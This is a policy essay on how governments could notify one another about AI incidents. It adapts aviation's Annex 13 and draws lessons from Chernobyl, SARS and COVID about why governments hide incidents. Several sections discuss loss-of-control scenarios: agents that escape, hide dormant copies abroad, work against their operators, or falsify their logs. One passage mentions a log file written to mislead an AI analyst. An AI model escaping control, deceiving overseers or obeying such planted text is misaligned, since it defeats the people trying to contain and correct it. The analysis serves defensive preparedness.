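Simple equipment has drawbacks. It cannot carry the large log files that technical teams need, so those would have to go separately, as they would if the sender split the message to protect sensitive details. Staff may also go back to ordinary email because it is easier, unless they use the simple system every day. Each government would also suspect hardware that came from the other. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union accepted this risk, and each sent the other teleprinters that printed the sender's alphabet. Today two governments could agree on an open design that each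 builds for itself and lets the other inspect.

If alignment proves easy, this equipment will mostly protect the line against human hackers, and governments already pay for that protection on their military networks. If alignment proves hard, officials may one day have to discuss an AI system that is trying to listen to their conversation, and they will not have time to build the equipment then. A few rooms, some trained staff and a supply of keys cost very little compared with either country's spending on AI.

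## Who else is told and what happens after an alert

The line between Washington and Beijing could carry a warning about an American AI agent in a Chinese power grid, but it doesn't connect Australia, Britain or most of the other countries that an incident can reach. Aviation has dealt with this problem for much longer. If an aircraft built in Brazil, registered in Ireland and flown by a Kenyan airline crashes in Tanzania, four governments each hold part of the evidence. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on international flying, has set out their obligations to each other since 1951.

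### How countries share an air accident

Annex 13 calls the country where an accident happens the state of occurrence. IATA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a short guide from the airlines' trade association, explains the procedure:

1. The state of occurrence promptly notifies the countries of registry, operator, design and manufacture. For jets and larger aircraft it also notifies the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency.
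2. Those countries acknowledge the message and send what they know about the aircraft and crew. Each has the right to send a representative, with technical advisers, to join the investigation.
3. The state of occurrence investigates or hands the job to another country or a regional body. If it does neither, any of the others may ask in writing to take over, and should go ahead if 30 days pass without an answer.
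4. If the accident draws a lot of public attention, the investigators should publish a preliminary report within 30 days, containing only established facts.
5. They send a draft of the final report to the participating countries, which have 30 days to comment, or 60 if they ask for longer. Comments that the investigators reject go in an appendix.
6. They publish the final report within 12 months if possible. If not, they publish a statement of progress on each anniversary of the accident.

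The final report also goes to countries that had no formal role. Under the rules published by Jordan's aviation regulator, CARC, recipients include any country whose citizens died or were seriously injured.

The only aim of the investigation is to prevent more accidents. Courts can still decide who was at fault, but in separate proceedings. Investigators who suspect sabotage inform the security authorities. The investigating body must be independent of the aviation regulator and of anyone else who could interfere. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI models in use, draws on a proposal by the researcher Chatzipanagiotis to bring two of these features, the separation of reports from liability and the independence of investigators, into the EU's AI rules.

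ICAO normally stays out of investigations unless the country in charge asks for help, according to Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*. The foreword to an older edition, ICAO's *Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2001), states that countries may depart from any provision except three duties that come from the treaty itself. After an accident involving death or serious injury, the country where it happened must hold an inquiry, let the country where the aircraft is registered send observers, and give that country the findings. An AI agreement could likewise combine a few duties that no country can drop with a longer procedure that countries adopt at different speeds.

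### Late reports and Flight 752

Governments follow the notification rules better than the reporting rules. Only 63% of 203 accidents between 2019 and 2023 had a completed report, according to IFALPA's *Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a leaflet from the international pilots' federation. The rate was 81% in the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet countries, and 19% in Africa, according to UBC's *Global airline safety improves in 2025 despite rise in fatalities*. In an earlier count in FlightGlobal, 113 of 242 accidents (47%) from 2018 to mid-2023 had final reports. That rate was probably lower partly because some of the accidents were only months old.

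Searle (2026), in *The Safety Paradox*, suggests that many countries have lost the ability to investigate accidents because they are now so rare. There was one for every 760,000 flights in 2025, compared with one for every 268,703 in 2005. Searle, IATA's safety director, hopes new amendments to Annex 13 will help by making it clearer that a country can delegate an inquiry or invite independent observers. Most countries will have the same trouble with AI. Incidents may be common worldwide, but a small country that sees one serious case in five years won't keep a team of specialists on standby.

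Inquiries can fail for lack of staff, but also because the country investigating is responsible for the incident. On 8 January 2020 Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Annex 13 gave Iran the investigation because the aircraft fell there, even though Iran's own forces had fired the missiles. Iranian officials denied for three days that a missile was involved. The flight recorders reached a French laboratory only in July. Iran's final report, in March 2021, blamed mistakes by an air defence unit, and Canada and Ukraine objected that it did not properly explain why the unit had fired.

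Annex 13 couldn't make Iran investigate itself honestly, but it did let other countries take part. Investigators from several of them were present when the French laboratory read the recorders, so Iran was not the only government that knew what was on them. A country with a conflict of interest can also let another country investigate. After Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 was shot down over Ukraine in 2014, Ukraine handed the inquiry to the Netherlands, which had lost the most people.

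### Four countries in an AI incident

Four countries can have a stake in an AI incident, and their roles correspond roughly to the ones in aviation.

| Country | Nearest aviation role | What it can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Where the developer is based | Design and manufacture | The developer's logs, and power over the company |
| Where the data centre is | Registry, loosely | Records from the servers, and power to have them switched off |
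| Where the user is | Operator | The identity of whoever ran the system, and the power to arrest them |
| Where the harm happens | Occurrence | Traces on the victim's systems, and the power to protect other targets |

The data centre is the weakest match in the comparison with aviation. An aircraft's registration is visible and seldom changes, but a cloud company can move a job between countries in minutes. One event can also have victims in twenty countries. If the user runs an open-weight model on their own machine, the developer's country has no logs to share.

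In aviation, the state of occurrence sends the first notice because a wreck is easy to notice. For AI, the duty should fall on whichever of the four countries learns of the event first. Annex 13 already has a similar rule that requires the country of registry or of the operator to tell the state of occurrence about a serious incident if that state doesn't know about it.

#### The Medicare breach

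The United States was the country of both the developer and the user, because OpenAI was running the agent itself. The harm occurred in Australia. As under the adapted health rule, the United States would have had to notify Australia in August if OpenAI had told the US government. If the agent was running in a data centre in a third country, the United States would have had to notify that country too.

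Australia would also have had a duty to notify Washington when its staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The news had come from OpenAI, an American company, but the US government could not be sure that OpenAI would tell it too.

Australia would then have led the investigation. The United States could have sent a representative, with OpenAI's engineers as advisers, much as Boeing's engineers assist American representatives at crash sites. Under Annex 13, a preliminary report is due 30 days after the accident, which would have been 19 July, before OpenAI had noticed anything. For AI, the 30 days should run from discovery. Counting from OpenAI's own record of 12 August, the report would have been due on 11 September, the day Services Australia first opened OpenAI's email.

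Australia's actual inquiry, which Information Age describes as a rapid review by government agencies, lacked the independence that Annex 13 requires. The Australian government withheld the findings, so other countries can copy its remedies but can't check for the same weakness at home.

#### Where the mapping breaks down

In the British test, the UK was the user's country, and Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub are all American. So the UK would have had to notify the US government, and also the government of anyone abroad whom the agents had approached.

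The Claude Code espionage campaign is a harder case. The United States should have warned the country of each target. Read literally, the rule would also have required it to notify the user's country, probably China, about a group probably linked to the Chinese state. No government would do that, so an AI version of Annex 13 needs an exception that lets the sender leave out a country it suspects of being behind the event. Governments would sometimes abuse the exception, but they probably would not sign an agreement without it.

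### Possible homes for a wider channel

Somebody has to keep the list of contact points up to date, maintain the forms and organise drills. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cites the Chicago Convention and the nuclear notification convention as precedents, and a UN agency supports each of them. AI has no such agency, but several existing bodies could do part of the work.

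| Candidate | Who belongs | What it does now | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | A small group of governments, including the US, the UK, Japan and the EU | Compares methods of testing models | Duty officers, and powers over developers |
| EU AI Office | The EU's 27 countries | Receives incident reports and supervises developers | Any role in harm outside the EU |
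| OECD | Mostly wealthy countries, without China | Maintains a common definition, a reporting form and a public monitor | Any emergency function |
| International Telecommunication Union (ITU) | Nearly every country | Helps countries set up computer emergency response teams | Experience with AI models |
| Computer emergency response teams | Hundreds of teams in about 100 countries | Pass on warnings and ask each other to shut down malicious servers | Access to developers' logs |
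| The UK's proposed Manchester Compact | The G20, if its members agree | Nothing yet | An agreed text, and permanent staff |

The safety institutes know most about the models. Their network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, would be a natural place to ask what an escaped system can do. But its scientists work office hours, and China was not a founding member. Its members can also be uninformed about incidents in their own countries, as Australia's institute was about the Medicare breach.

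The EU AI Office has the strongest legal position because it can demand information from developers. But a government in Asia or Africa has little reason to send a confidential warning through another region's regulator.

*Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025), a study of India, proposes that the ITU, a UN agency, extend its support for emergency response teams to cover AI incidents beyond cybersecurity. This would help the countries with the fewest resources. But the ITU mostly builds national teams and would need a new mandate to handle urgent alerts itself. The UN's scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both created in 2025, are for assessment and discussion.

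The emergency response teams are the best starting point. They already exchange messages at night about machines in each other's countries, through FIRST, a global association, and APCERT, a regional one, and a break-in by an AI agent leaves mostly the same signs as any other. A scheme built on them would need the safety institutes on call to answer questions about the model. It would still be subject to politics, since some national teams belong to intelligence agencies, and in 2019 FIRST suspended the Chinese company Huawei because of American export controls.

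Wilkinson and colleagues argue, in a Chatham House study cited by Schwab and colleagues, that serious global coordination on AI will become feasible only after a cross-border crisis, and only where governments can build on existing institutions. If they are right, the most useful preparation is to give the response teams a form, a list of AI contacts and some practice.

The Manchester Compact could supply the political backing. The Prime Minister's Office (2026), in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, announced on 30 November that Britain would seek the agreement during its presidency of the G20 next year. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, wants four guardrails:

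- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors

The AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami this month. The second guardrail covers what developers report to governments and the public. Adding one sentence would commit governments to passing those reports on to the countries affected. The G20 has no permanent secretariat, so it could endorse a channel but not run one.

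### After a warning about misuse

A government that receives a warning about misuse needs to know whether the attacker has already been inside its networks. Its cyber agency can send the signs of intrusion listed in the alert to likely targets so they can search their logs. Owners of vulnerable systems should patch or disconnect them without waiting for proof. Services Australia, for example, began strengthening its portal while it was still checking OpenAI's report.

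Only the developer can block the attacker's accounts, so a foreign government has to ask the developer to do it, either directly or through the developer's government. Blocking an account also shows the attacker that someone has noticed, and they may open another or switch to an open-weight model that nobody can block. Police sometimes prefer to watch for a few days to learn who is involved. That is reasonable while the attacker is only looking around, but not once a hospital is in danger.

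Finding the people responsible takes longer and requires evidence that a court will accept. Governments already have a channel for this. Parties to the Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime, must each have a contact point available at all hours, and can ask one another to preserve computer data for at least 60 days while they prepare a formal request. China and Russia are not parties. The treaty is also designed for criminal investigations, so it is of little use when an AI system acted without anyone directing it.

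Governments can look beyond the targets named in an alert. After a recent attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, Burnham ordered an investigation into the cause and a review of every department's cyber defences. Burnham said the attack's speed and nature suggested the attackers had used AI tools. A planned law will require operators of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, but the government has promised only to review whether the rules should cover its own services.

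### After a warning about loss of control

In a loss-of-control event there may be no one to arrest and no account to block. The receiving government has to work on what the AI system needs in order to keep running, which means computers, network connections and working passwords. It can:

- isolate the machines the system has reached
- cancel every password and access key that the system could have read, including those it may not have used
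- ask hosting companies to shut down any computing that the system is using
- preserve the logs before anyone wipes or rebuilds a machine

The logs are easy to lose, because the quickest way to get a hospital working again is often to reinstall everything. Sidhu and colleagues say that investigators need a record of what the agent did and of any changes to its task or permissions. They also need the organisation's records, including records of who approved the agent's use and which safeguards it was meant to have. Current agents' memory systems may not keep enough to reconstruct events, particularly when several agents work together. AISI disconnected its machines within an hour of the alarm but could still replay the scenario months later.

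A rogue AI agent may be running on machines in another country. Ross Gruetzemacher, in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, points out that when a system is established in several countries, governments must either coordinate or violate each other's sovereignty. A government that hacks into a foreign data centre to stop a rogue agent would look much like an attacker. Asking the host country to shut the agent down is far better, and the request will go faster if that country already knows which official can order a shutdown and under what law.

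#### Which measures suit which event

Plans for this kind of emergency are recent. Gruetzemacher's survey of the field includes two RAND studies. Somani and colleagues emphasise the readiness of organisations, while Boudreaux and colleagues emphasise the institutions that governments need in place beforehand. The survey also covers work on AI incident response by Jeanmaire and Boger at The Future Society, a non-profit. Gruetzemacher's own framework deals only with catastrophic events, but its mildest class of measures would also suit smaller ones.

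The framework separates AI systems that deliberately undermine human control from systems that get out of control for other reasons, such as many agents reacting to each other faster than people can follow. The second kind needs circuit-breakers, automatic cut-offs like those that halt trading in a falling stock market. A system working against its operators will adapt to a fixed cut-off, so officials need a planned series of increasingly strong steps.

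| Severity | System works against its operators | System slips out of control for other reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular machines | Automatic off-switches, human checkpoints |
| Middle | Wider network shutdowns, international response | Emergency shutdowns by regulators |
| Highest | Shutdown of critical infrastructure, despite great harm | Shutdowns across several countries |

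At first, officials won't know whether they are dealing with misuse or loss of control. The cautious course is to begin with steps that suit both and are easy to reverse, such as isolating machines and changing passwords. If the system might be hiding copies of itself, governments should also agree on a time to act together, because shutting down one copy could alert the others.

Gruetzemacher argues that the response must continue after containment. A contained system may have left dormant copies elsewhere, and if officials reconnect everything too early, those copies could restart the incident. Gomez and colleagues judge how far recovery has progressed by asking whether the event is contained, whether people have regained control, whether technical systems have been restored, and whether society has returned to its earlier state. The Medicare breach met the first two conditions before anyone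 noticed it. If an agent had published thousands of patients' records, society would never return to its earlier state.

If alignment is easy, most events will stay in the right-hand column and existing cyber teams could manage them with a few additions, but if it is hard, planning will need to focus on the left-hand column. The measures in the upper rows would then cause severe harm themselves, since a long power cut kills people. Gruetzemacher therefore wants governments to invest now in food supplies, medicines and backup power. Ministers are more likely to order a shutdown in time if they know that hospitals can survive it.

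Governments can also prepare for particular models. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that the EU's Code of Practice asks developers to estimate when they might build a model above their highest existing risk tier. These estimates would give authorities some months to arrange specialists and legal powers.

### Exercises

The World Internet Conference found that a lack of cross-border exercises was among the clearest gaps in the 24 countries it assessed. Most exercises on record have been national. In June 2024 the American cyber agency CISA held what it described as the US government's first tabletop exercise on an AI security incident, with more than 50 experts from agencies and companies. It held a second that September and used the lessons in an information-sharing guide published in January 2025.

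Those exercises focused on attacks that target or use AI systems. RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario came closer to loss of control. Participants played senior American officials in a cyber crisis whose cause was unclear at first, and their choices depended heavily on whether they blamed a foreign state, criminals or an AI system.

The emergency response teams have more experience with cross-border exercises. APCERT runs a yearly drill in which teams from across the Asia-Pacific region work through the same invented attack. Adding an AI agent with no human attacker behind it would take little extra work, and would show whether teams used to looking for an attacker can cope when there isn't one. A developer should take part too, since it would hold the agent's logs.

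## Why governments hide incidents and what makes them report

A government with a good reporting form, a working communication line and practised staff can still decide not to report an incident. Governments have kept quiet about nuclear accidents and epidemics that their neighbours badly needed to know about, usually for reasons that made sense to them at the time.

### A simple inequality

Suppose a government knows about an incident that other countries haven't noticed. If it considers only its own interests, it should report when

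C < H + p × K

- **C** is the cost of disclosure, such as lost trade, lawsuits, new restrictions and embarrassment.
- **H** is the help that reporting brings.
- **p** is the chance that others will find out if the government says nothing.
- **K** is the cost of being caught. It includes most of C, because the restrictions usually arrive anyway, plus the price of having lied.

Researchers have built fuller models of this choice for disease outbreaks. *Incentives for reporting infectious disease outbreaks* treats it as a signalling game, in which a government has private but imperfect evidence of an outbreak. One result is that some sanctions encourage reporting. If other governments restrict trade with any country they only suspect of hiding an outbreak, a government can no longer protect its trade by staying silent.

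*Empowered by Information* (Ge 2025) models how powerful countries respond to an outbreak with aid, border closures or both. They send more aid to countries with which they have strong ties and impose fewer border closures on them, because closures would hurt their own economies too. Well-connected countries therefore report willingly, while isolated ones hide outbreaks unless they expect WHO to announce them anyway.

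The table applies the inequality to two AI incidents. The numbers are invented, on a scale where 100 is the worst damage one incident could do to the government.

| | Misuse attack that the victim can already see | Loss-of-control event still inside a laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| C | 20: embarrassment and some lawsuits | 50: foreign restrictions, lawsuits, and a rival learns what the model can do |
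| H | 10: evidence for the police | 10: advice from foreign experts |
| p | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| K | 40 | 80 |
| H + p × K | 10 + 32 = 42 | 10 + 8 = 18 |
| Best choice | Report | Stay silent |

The loss from being caught is twice as large in the laboratory case, but the government still does better by staying silent. Reporting would be the better choice only if the chance of discovery, p, exceeded 50%. Raising p to 0.3 or cutting C to 30 is not enough on its own, but with both changes the government reports (30 is less than 10 + 24).

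The calculation changes again if the system copies itself to servers abroad. Only foreign governments can shut those servers down, so H might rise to 30, and p to 0.6 because outsiders could find the copies. The right-hand side becomes 78, well above the cost of disclosure. A self-interested government will therefore tend to stay silent while an incident is contained and report it once containment has failed, when its neighbours have much less time to respond.

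In the inequality, a government is one person who knows everything, but in practice bad news has to pass through several layers of people, each with their own reasons to withhold it. If each of five people in a row passes it on four times out of five, it reaches the top about a third of the time.

### Chernobyl

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded early on Saturday 26 April 1986. Soviet authorities evacuated the nearest town on Sunday afternoon but told no other country. On Monday morning a worker's shoes set off a radiation alarm at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant about 1,100 kilometres away. The Swedes first suspected their own reactor, then worked out from the wind direction that the radiation had come from the Soviet Union. Soviet officials at first denied knowing of any accident. That evening, after Sweden had said it would alert the IAEA, Soviet television broadcast a statement a few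 sentences long.

The Soviet Union was unlikely to keep the 1986 Chernobyl accident secret, because fallout crosses borders and its mixture of isotopes shows that it came from a reactor. Secrecy also hurt countries that had hidden nothing when the European Community suspended imports of fresh food from most of Eastern Europe in May. In August Soviet scientists gave foreign experts in Vienna a surprisingly detailed account, but it mostly blamed the operators and played down faults in the reactor's design. The Soviet Union was still running other reactors of the same type, and outsiders had little chance of finding those faults on their own.

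The notification convention that governments adopted that September sets no penalty for failing to report an accident. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium-106. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel. Russia denied that the plant was responsible, and no country has ever reported the release under the convention. The levels in Europe were harmless, so other governments had little reason to penalize Russia for its denial.

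The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk in 1979 is a closer match for the laboratory column. Spores escaped from a Soviet military facility and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, partly because the truth would have exposed a weapons programme that a treaty banned. Moscow kept Chernobyl secret for less than three days, but it did not admit the Sverdlovsk leak until 1992, although American officials had suspected one from early on.

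AI incidents look more like Sverdlovsk than Chernobyl in this respect. A break-in by an AI agent leaves nothing equivalent to Chernobyl's isotopes, as Hugging Face found. An incident confined to the developer's computers may leave no trace outside them.

### SARS

SARS, a severe respiratory disease, began spreading in southern China in mid-November 2002. According to Ge, WHO got one of its first hints on 27 November from a system that scans online news in several languages. The Chinese government dismissed WHO's request for more information, and WHO could not warn other countries without China's consent.

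After Hong Kong's media reported an outbreak of unusual pneumonia, WHO asked China about it again on 10 February 2003. The next day China reported 300 cases and five deaths and stressed that the outbreak was under control. Later that month an infected doctor travelled from Guangzhou to Hong Kong and infected residents and international travellers. WHO issued its first global alert on 12 March. The disease spread to 29 countries and infected more than 8,000 people, according to *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags*.

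China did suffer the economic damage it had reason to fear. *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency* reports that hotels in China lost 80% of their guests. But those losses came from an epidemic that had spread for months under partial secrecy, so they show little about how much damage an early report would have done.

In April Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, told journalists that Beijing's hospitals had far more cases than the government admitted. On 20 April the government dismissed the health minister and Beijing's mayor, and raised the city's case count from 37 to 339. The dismissals gave Chinese officials a personal reason to worry about being caught hiding cases.

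### COVID-19

News travelled much faster in December 2019. Doctors in Wuhan noticed clusters of strange pneumonia, sent samples for testing and told the local health authorities. The city's health commission sent hospitals two urgent notices on 30 December. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *COVID-19* (2021), a review that WHO's member states had requested, describes the three routes by which WHO found out the next day:

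- Taiwan's disease control agency saw media reports and emailed WHO to ask about them.
- ProMED, a website that tracks outbreaks, published a machine translation of a Chinese news story, and WHO's monitoring system picked it up.
- WHO's office in China read a public bulletin from the Wuhan commission about 27 cases.

None of these was a formal notification from Beijing. On 3 January WHO used its power to demand verification, and Chinese officials briefed it the same day on 44 cases. WHO alerted all governments two days later.

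The outbreak stayed secret for only about a day, but important details took longer to come out. The Wuhan Institute of Virology had sequenced nearly the whole genome by 2 January, but no sequence became public until 11 January. On 3 January, police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning colleagues. Chinese experts publicly confirmed on 20 January that the virus was spreading between people. The panel had already judged, in its *Second report on progress* (2021), that Chinese authorities could have applied public health measures more forcefully in January.

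Its final report was at least as critical of everyone else. The panel thought that WHO could have advised countries early on to assume that the virus spread between people. It concluded that the health regulations, with their step-by-step rules on confidentiality and verification, "serve to constrain rather than facilitate rapid action". WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January, but most countries did little until March, and the panel called February 2020 "a lost month". Those countries had waited to see what happened because that seemed to have fewer drawbacks than acting.

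This affects the inequality because H depends on what the recipients do. A government that expects its warning to sit unread for a month has less reason to accept the downsides of sending it.

### Omicron and the meningitis vaccines

Scientists in South Africa and Botswana identified a heavily mutated variant of the COVID-19 virus in November 2021. South Africa reported it to WHO on 24 November, as the health regulations require, and announced it publicly the next day. That evening Britain said it would suspend flights from six countries in southern Africa, and the European Union and the United States soon imposed restrictions too. South Africa's foreign ministry said the bans were "akin to punishing South Africa for its advanced genomic sequencing".

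Dutch scientists then found the variant, by then named Omicron, in samples taken in the Netherlands on 19 and 23 November, before South Africa reported it. Britain and the United States lifted their bans in December, when Omicron was already spreading widely in both countries.

Going by the inequality alone, South Africa reported mainly because p was close to 1, since laboratories in several countries were sequencing the virus and sharing the results. That probably gives too little credit to its scientists, who had a strong habit of publishing. But South Africa lost flights after it reported, which gives the next country to find a variant an economic reason not to.

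*Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) measures how governments respond to such rewards and punishments, using meningitis reports from African countries. After an outbreak during the 1987 pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to be vaccinated and reportedly concentrated on travellers from countries known to have the disease. In the following years, a further 5% of African countries stopped reporting cases each year. From 1996, WHO and its partners supplied subsidised vaccines to countries that could show they had an epidemic, and 6.2% more countries reported cases each year.

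Reports of measles, which neither policy affected, showed no such swings. The drop in meningitis reports was steepest outside the "meningitis belt", the band of countries where epidemics are common. Nobody would have believed a country inside the belt that suddenly claimed to have no cases, so its p in the inequality was already high.

Laxminarayan and colleagues warn that their observational study can't prove causes. The vaccine scheme also introduced a standard method of reporting, which may account for part of the rise. The fall after the Saudi rules is only weakly significant when measles is the comparison, but the rise after the vaccines is robust.

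The incentive to report incidents also affects whether anyone looks for them. *The Right Combination of Carrots and Sticks*, a Resources article about a game-theory model of reporting, explains that a country with more to gain from reporting an outbreak also has more to gain from detecting it. Similarly, an AI developer or government that expects only trouble from reporting an incident has a reason not to search its old logs for one.

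### The power to demand an answer

The SARS episode persuaded governments to give WHO more power to gather and share information, in health regulations that took effect in 2007. WHO may now use reports from newspapers, websites, other countries and anyone else. It must first ask the government concerned to verify them, and the government has 24 hours to send an initial reply and the information it has. If the government refuses WHO's offer to help assess the risk, WHO can share what it knows with other countries.

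The rules also give governments some reason to volunteer information. WHO normally doesn't share a government's report with other countries until a condition applies, such as confirmed international spread. Information that WHO gets from other sources doesn't have that protection. Informants are less protected than governments that report, because WHO may keep a source confidential only where it can justify doing so.

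Amendments that countries agreed in 2024 slightly strengthen these powers. Under the old text, which Ge quotes, WHO "may" share information about an uncooperative country. Under the new text, it "should", though still only if the risk is large enough, and WHO must take the country's views into account. A Council of the European Union document marking the changes shows the same shift from "may" to "should" in the rule on keeping WHO informed about unclear events. Countries rejected a proposal for an early alert below the level of a full emergency.

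A new committee of member countries, which first met from 31 August to 2 September 2026, oversees how governments carry out the rules but can't punish anyone. Ramakrishnan and Gopakumar (2026), writing for the campaign group Third World Network, quote draft terms that base its work on "collaboration and peer-learning approaches".

#### Has it worked?

The evidence mostly points to a modest improvement in reporting. Ge found that after the 2007 reform WHO published more outbreak reports from countries politically distant from the United States and its allies, but not from countries distant from China or Russia. This fits the model, since Western countries imposed most of the border closures and countries distant from the West had the most to fear from them. However, Ge could count only published reports, not the outbreaks that stayed hidden.

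*Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks* also found that countries reported outbreaks faster after adopting the regulations, though it cautioned that a sharp change in 2003 could have distorted the result. It linked faster reporting to civil liberties, and *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags* linked it to internet access and press freedom. Journalists and doctors who can speak freely raise p. *Concealing Disease*, which covers 1996 to 2014, found that both unwillingness to report and weak surveillance cause delays. WHO has told its member states that it still sees delays when it asks them to verify informal reports.

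A more basic limit of the 24-hour deadline is that a prompt reply can leave important questions unanswered. Early in the COVID-19 outbreak, China replied promptly to the request of 3 January, but its reply did not settle whether the virus was spreading between people.

#### The countries outside

By early 2026 eleven countries had rejected the 2024 amendments, so the older text still applied to them. Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, the Netherlands and the Philippines did so because their parliaments had to approve first, and are expected to join. Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States seem to have objected on political grounds, mostly sovereignty.

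The American position is odd, because in 2022 the United States proposed a broad package of amendments to fix the regulations' weaknesses. Under President Trump it rejected the resulting amendments, and in January 2026 it left WHO. In October 2026 the UN General Assembly adopted a declaration on pandemics with the support of 153 countries. The United States, Israel and Argentina opposed it, according to Arete News' *U.N. adopts pandemic declaration as global health divisions deepen* (2026).

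Most of the leading AI developers are American, so the United States would have to send the most AI alerts. It seems unlikely to let an international body publish information about those companies without its consent. A weaker rule might be acceptable on the US–China line, such as requiring a reply within 24 hours to an "Is this yours?" message. If no reply came, the country that asked would be free to warn others. This would raise p a little and would need no new institution.

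### Export controls, lawsuits and rivals

An AI alert could harm the sender more than a health alert, because AI is the main field of competition between the two countries most likely to send one, the United States and China. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning American think tank, reports that state attorneys general opened investigations into OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. Separately, the US government applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them off the market for weeks. The controls were not a response to an alert, but a Chinese company could reasonably expect worse treatment if Beijing reported that one of the company's models had escaped.

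China has the same worry in reverse. The think tank quotes a post in which the state broadcaster CCTV asked for a distinction between "a genuine security threat" and "merely technological competition". The post was widely read as setting out Beijing's conditions for the September talks.

The usual remedy is to promise not to penalise those who report promptly. European aviation rules require people to report incidents, protect those who do, and remove their names. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) suggests a similar approach for the EU's AI rules. It contrasts this with the Biological Weapons Convention, where fear of exposing commercial secrets contributed to under-reporting. Bommasani and colleagues expect incident reporting to work better with safe harbours, or where everyone who reports shares an interest in reducing the risk.

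Few people can make the promise. The White House can't bind state attorneys general, private plaintiffs or the next president, and neither government can stop customers from leaving. Under the health regulations, countries are already supposed to avoid unnecessary interference with travel and trade, but that did not help South Africa. Under the 2024 amendments, WHO's director-general can only help countries talk to each other about such interference.

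A narrower promise is more believable. The receiving government could agree not to use an alert as grounds for new export controls, while staying free to act on anything it learns independently. The sender would still have to trust the receiver to keep its word, because a government can usually find another reason for a restriction it already wanted.

Raising H may be easier. For a smaller country, the equivalent of the meningitis vaccine could be quick access, if it reports, to the developer's engineers and to testers at the AI safety institutes. The United States and China have plenty of engineers, so foreign advice is worth little to them. They do need other governments' help to switch off servers abroad, but only after a system has escaped.

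### "It escaped" as an excuse

If governments get used to hearing that AI agents break into systems on their own, a state that orders an attack can falsely claim that its agent escaped. An innocent government will also be harder to believe, because the victim will know that a guilty one would say the same thing.

An example with invented numbers shows how much evidence can help. An agent from country A shuts down a port in country B, and officials in B think there is a 30% chance that A did it on purpose. A says the agent escaped, but it would say this either way, so the estimate should stay at about 30%. Now suppose an innocent government could produce convincing logs nine times out of ten, while a guilty one could fake them one time in four. If A produces convincing logs, the estimate should fall to about 11%. If it can't, the estimate should rise to about 76%, even if A is innocent and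 its developer deleted the records.

Logs are better evidence if A could not have edited them. Developers could compute a fingerprint of each day's logs, a short string that changes if the file does, and deposit it with a neutral body. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the contents, but anyone who later sees the logs can use it to check that they are the originals. Cloud companies in other countries also hold records of the traffic. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) point out in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on satellite monitoring and on-site inspection while they were rivals. Checking logs would be a smaller project than either.

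The method has two serious weaknesses. First, a state could deliberately loosen an agent's safeguards, point it roughly at a target and release it. The logs would then be genuine, and the only evidence of intent would be the memory of whoever gave the order. Second, if alignment fails, a deceptive system's logs may be false or missing, so an innocent government would often have nothing convincing to offer. If such a government could produce good logs only half the time, producing them would lower B's estimate to 18% instead of 11%. Failing to produce them would also have less effect, raising the estimate to about 39%. Evidence would therefore settle fewer disputes where escapes were most common.

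It would help if governments gained less by claiming that an AI agent had escaped. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice did not find that Albania had laid the mines, but held it responsible because it must have known about them and had not warned the ships. On the same principle, a country whose agent escaped could owe the victims a warning, the agent's logs and help with repairs, whether or not anyone intended the harm. Claiming an escape might then answer an accusation of aggression, but the government would still have these obligations. Enforcement would be slow. Albania did not settle the compensation until the 1990s.

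### Alerts that spy or mislead

A government can benefit from sending a false alert. It could warn a rival that a rogue agent is hiding in a certain kind of server, then watch which machines the rival isolates and how long this takes. From this it could learn which systems matter most and how good the rival's defences are. A false alert might also persuade a competitor to take a data centre offline during a training run.

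Follow-up questions are just as awkward, because a frightened official needs to ask which tools the agent had, and a spy would like the same information. Even the attached evidence can be used for an attack, since a log file might contain text written to mislead any AI system that analyses it.

Governments could agree in advance on a list of follow-up questions, limited to what a recipient needs to protect itself, and accept "we can't answer that" as a reply. A question outside the list would then stand out as a possible attempt to spy. But a fixed list would work worst for new kinds of incident, when officials have the most to ask. Refusing to answer also reveals information. If a government answers every question about an escaped model except whether it has copied itself, the other side will probably infer that it has.

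A government that receives an alert can probably best protect itself against a false one by starting with reversible steps, as it would after any unclear alert. Concern for reputation also discourages false alerts, because other governments won't believe the true alerts of a government that has sent false ones. This deterrent is weak for a government that expects to need the channel only once, for instance on the eve of a war.

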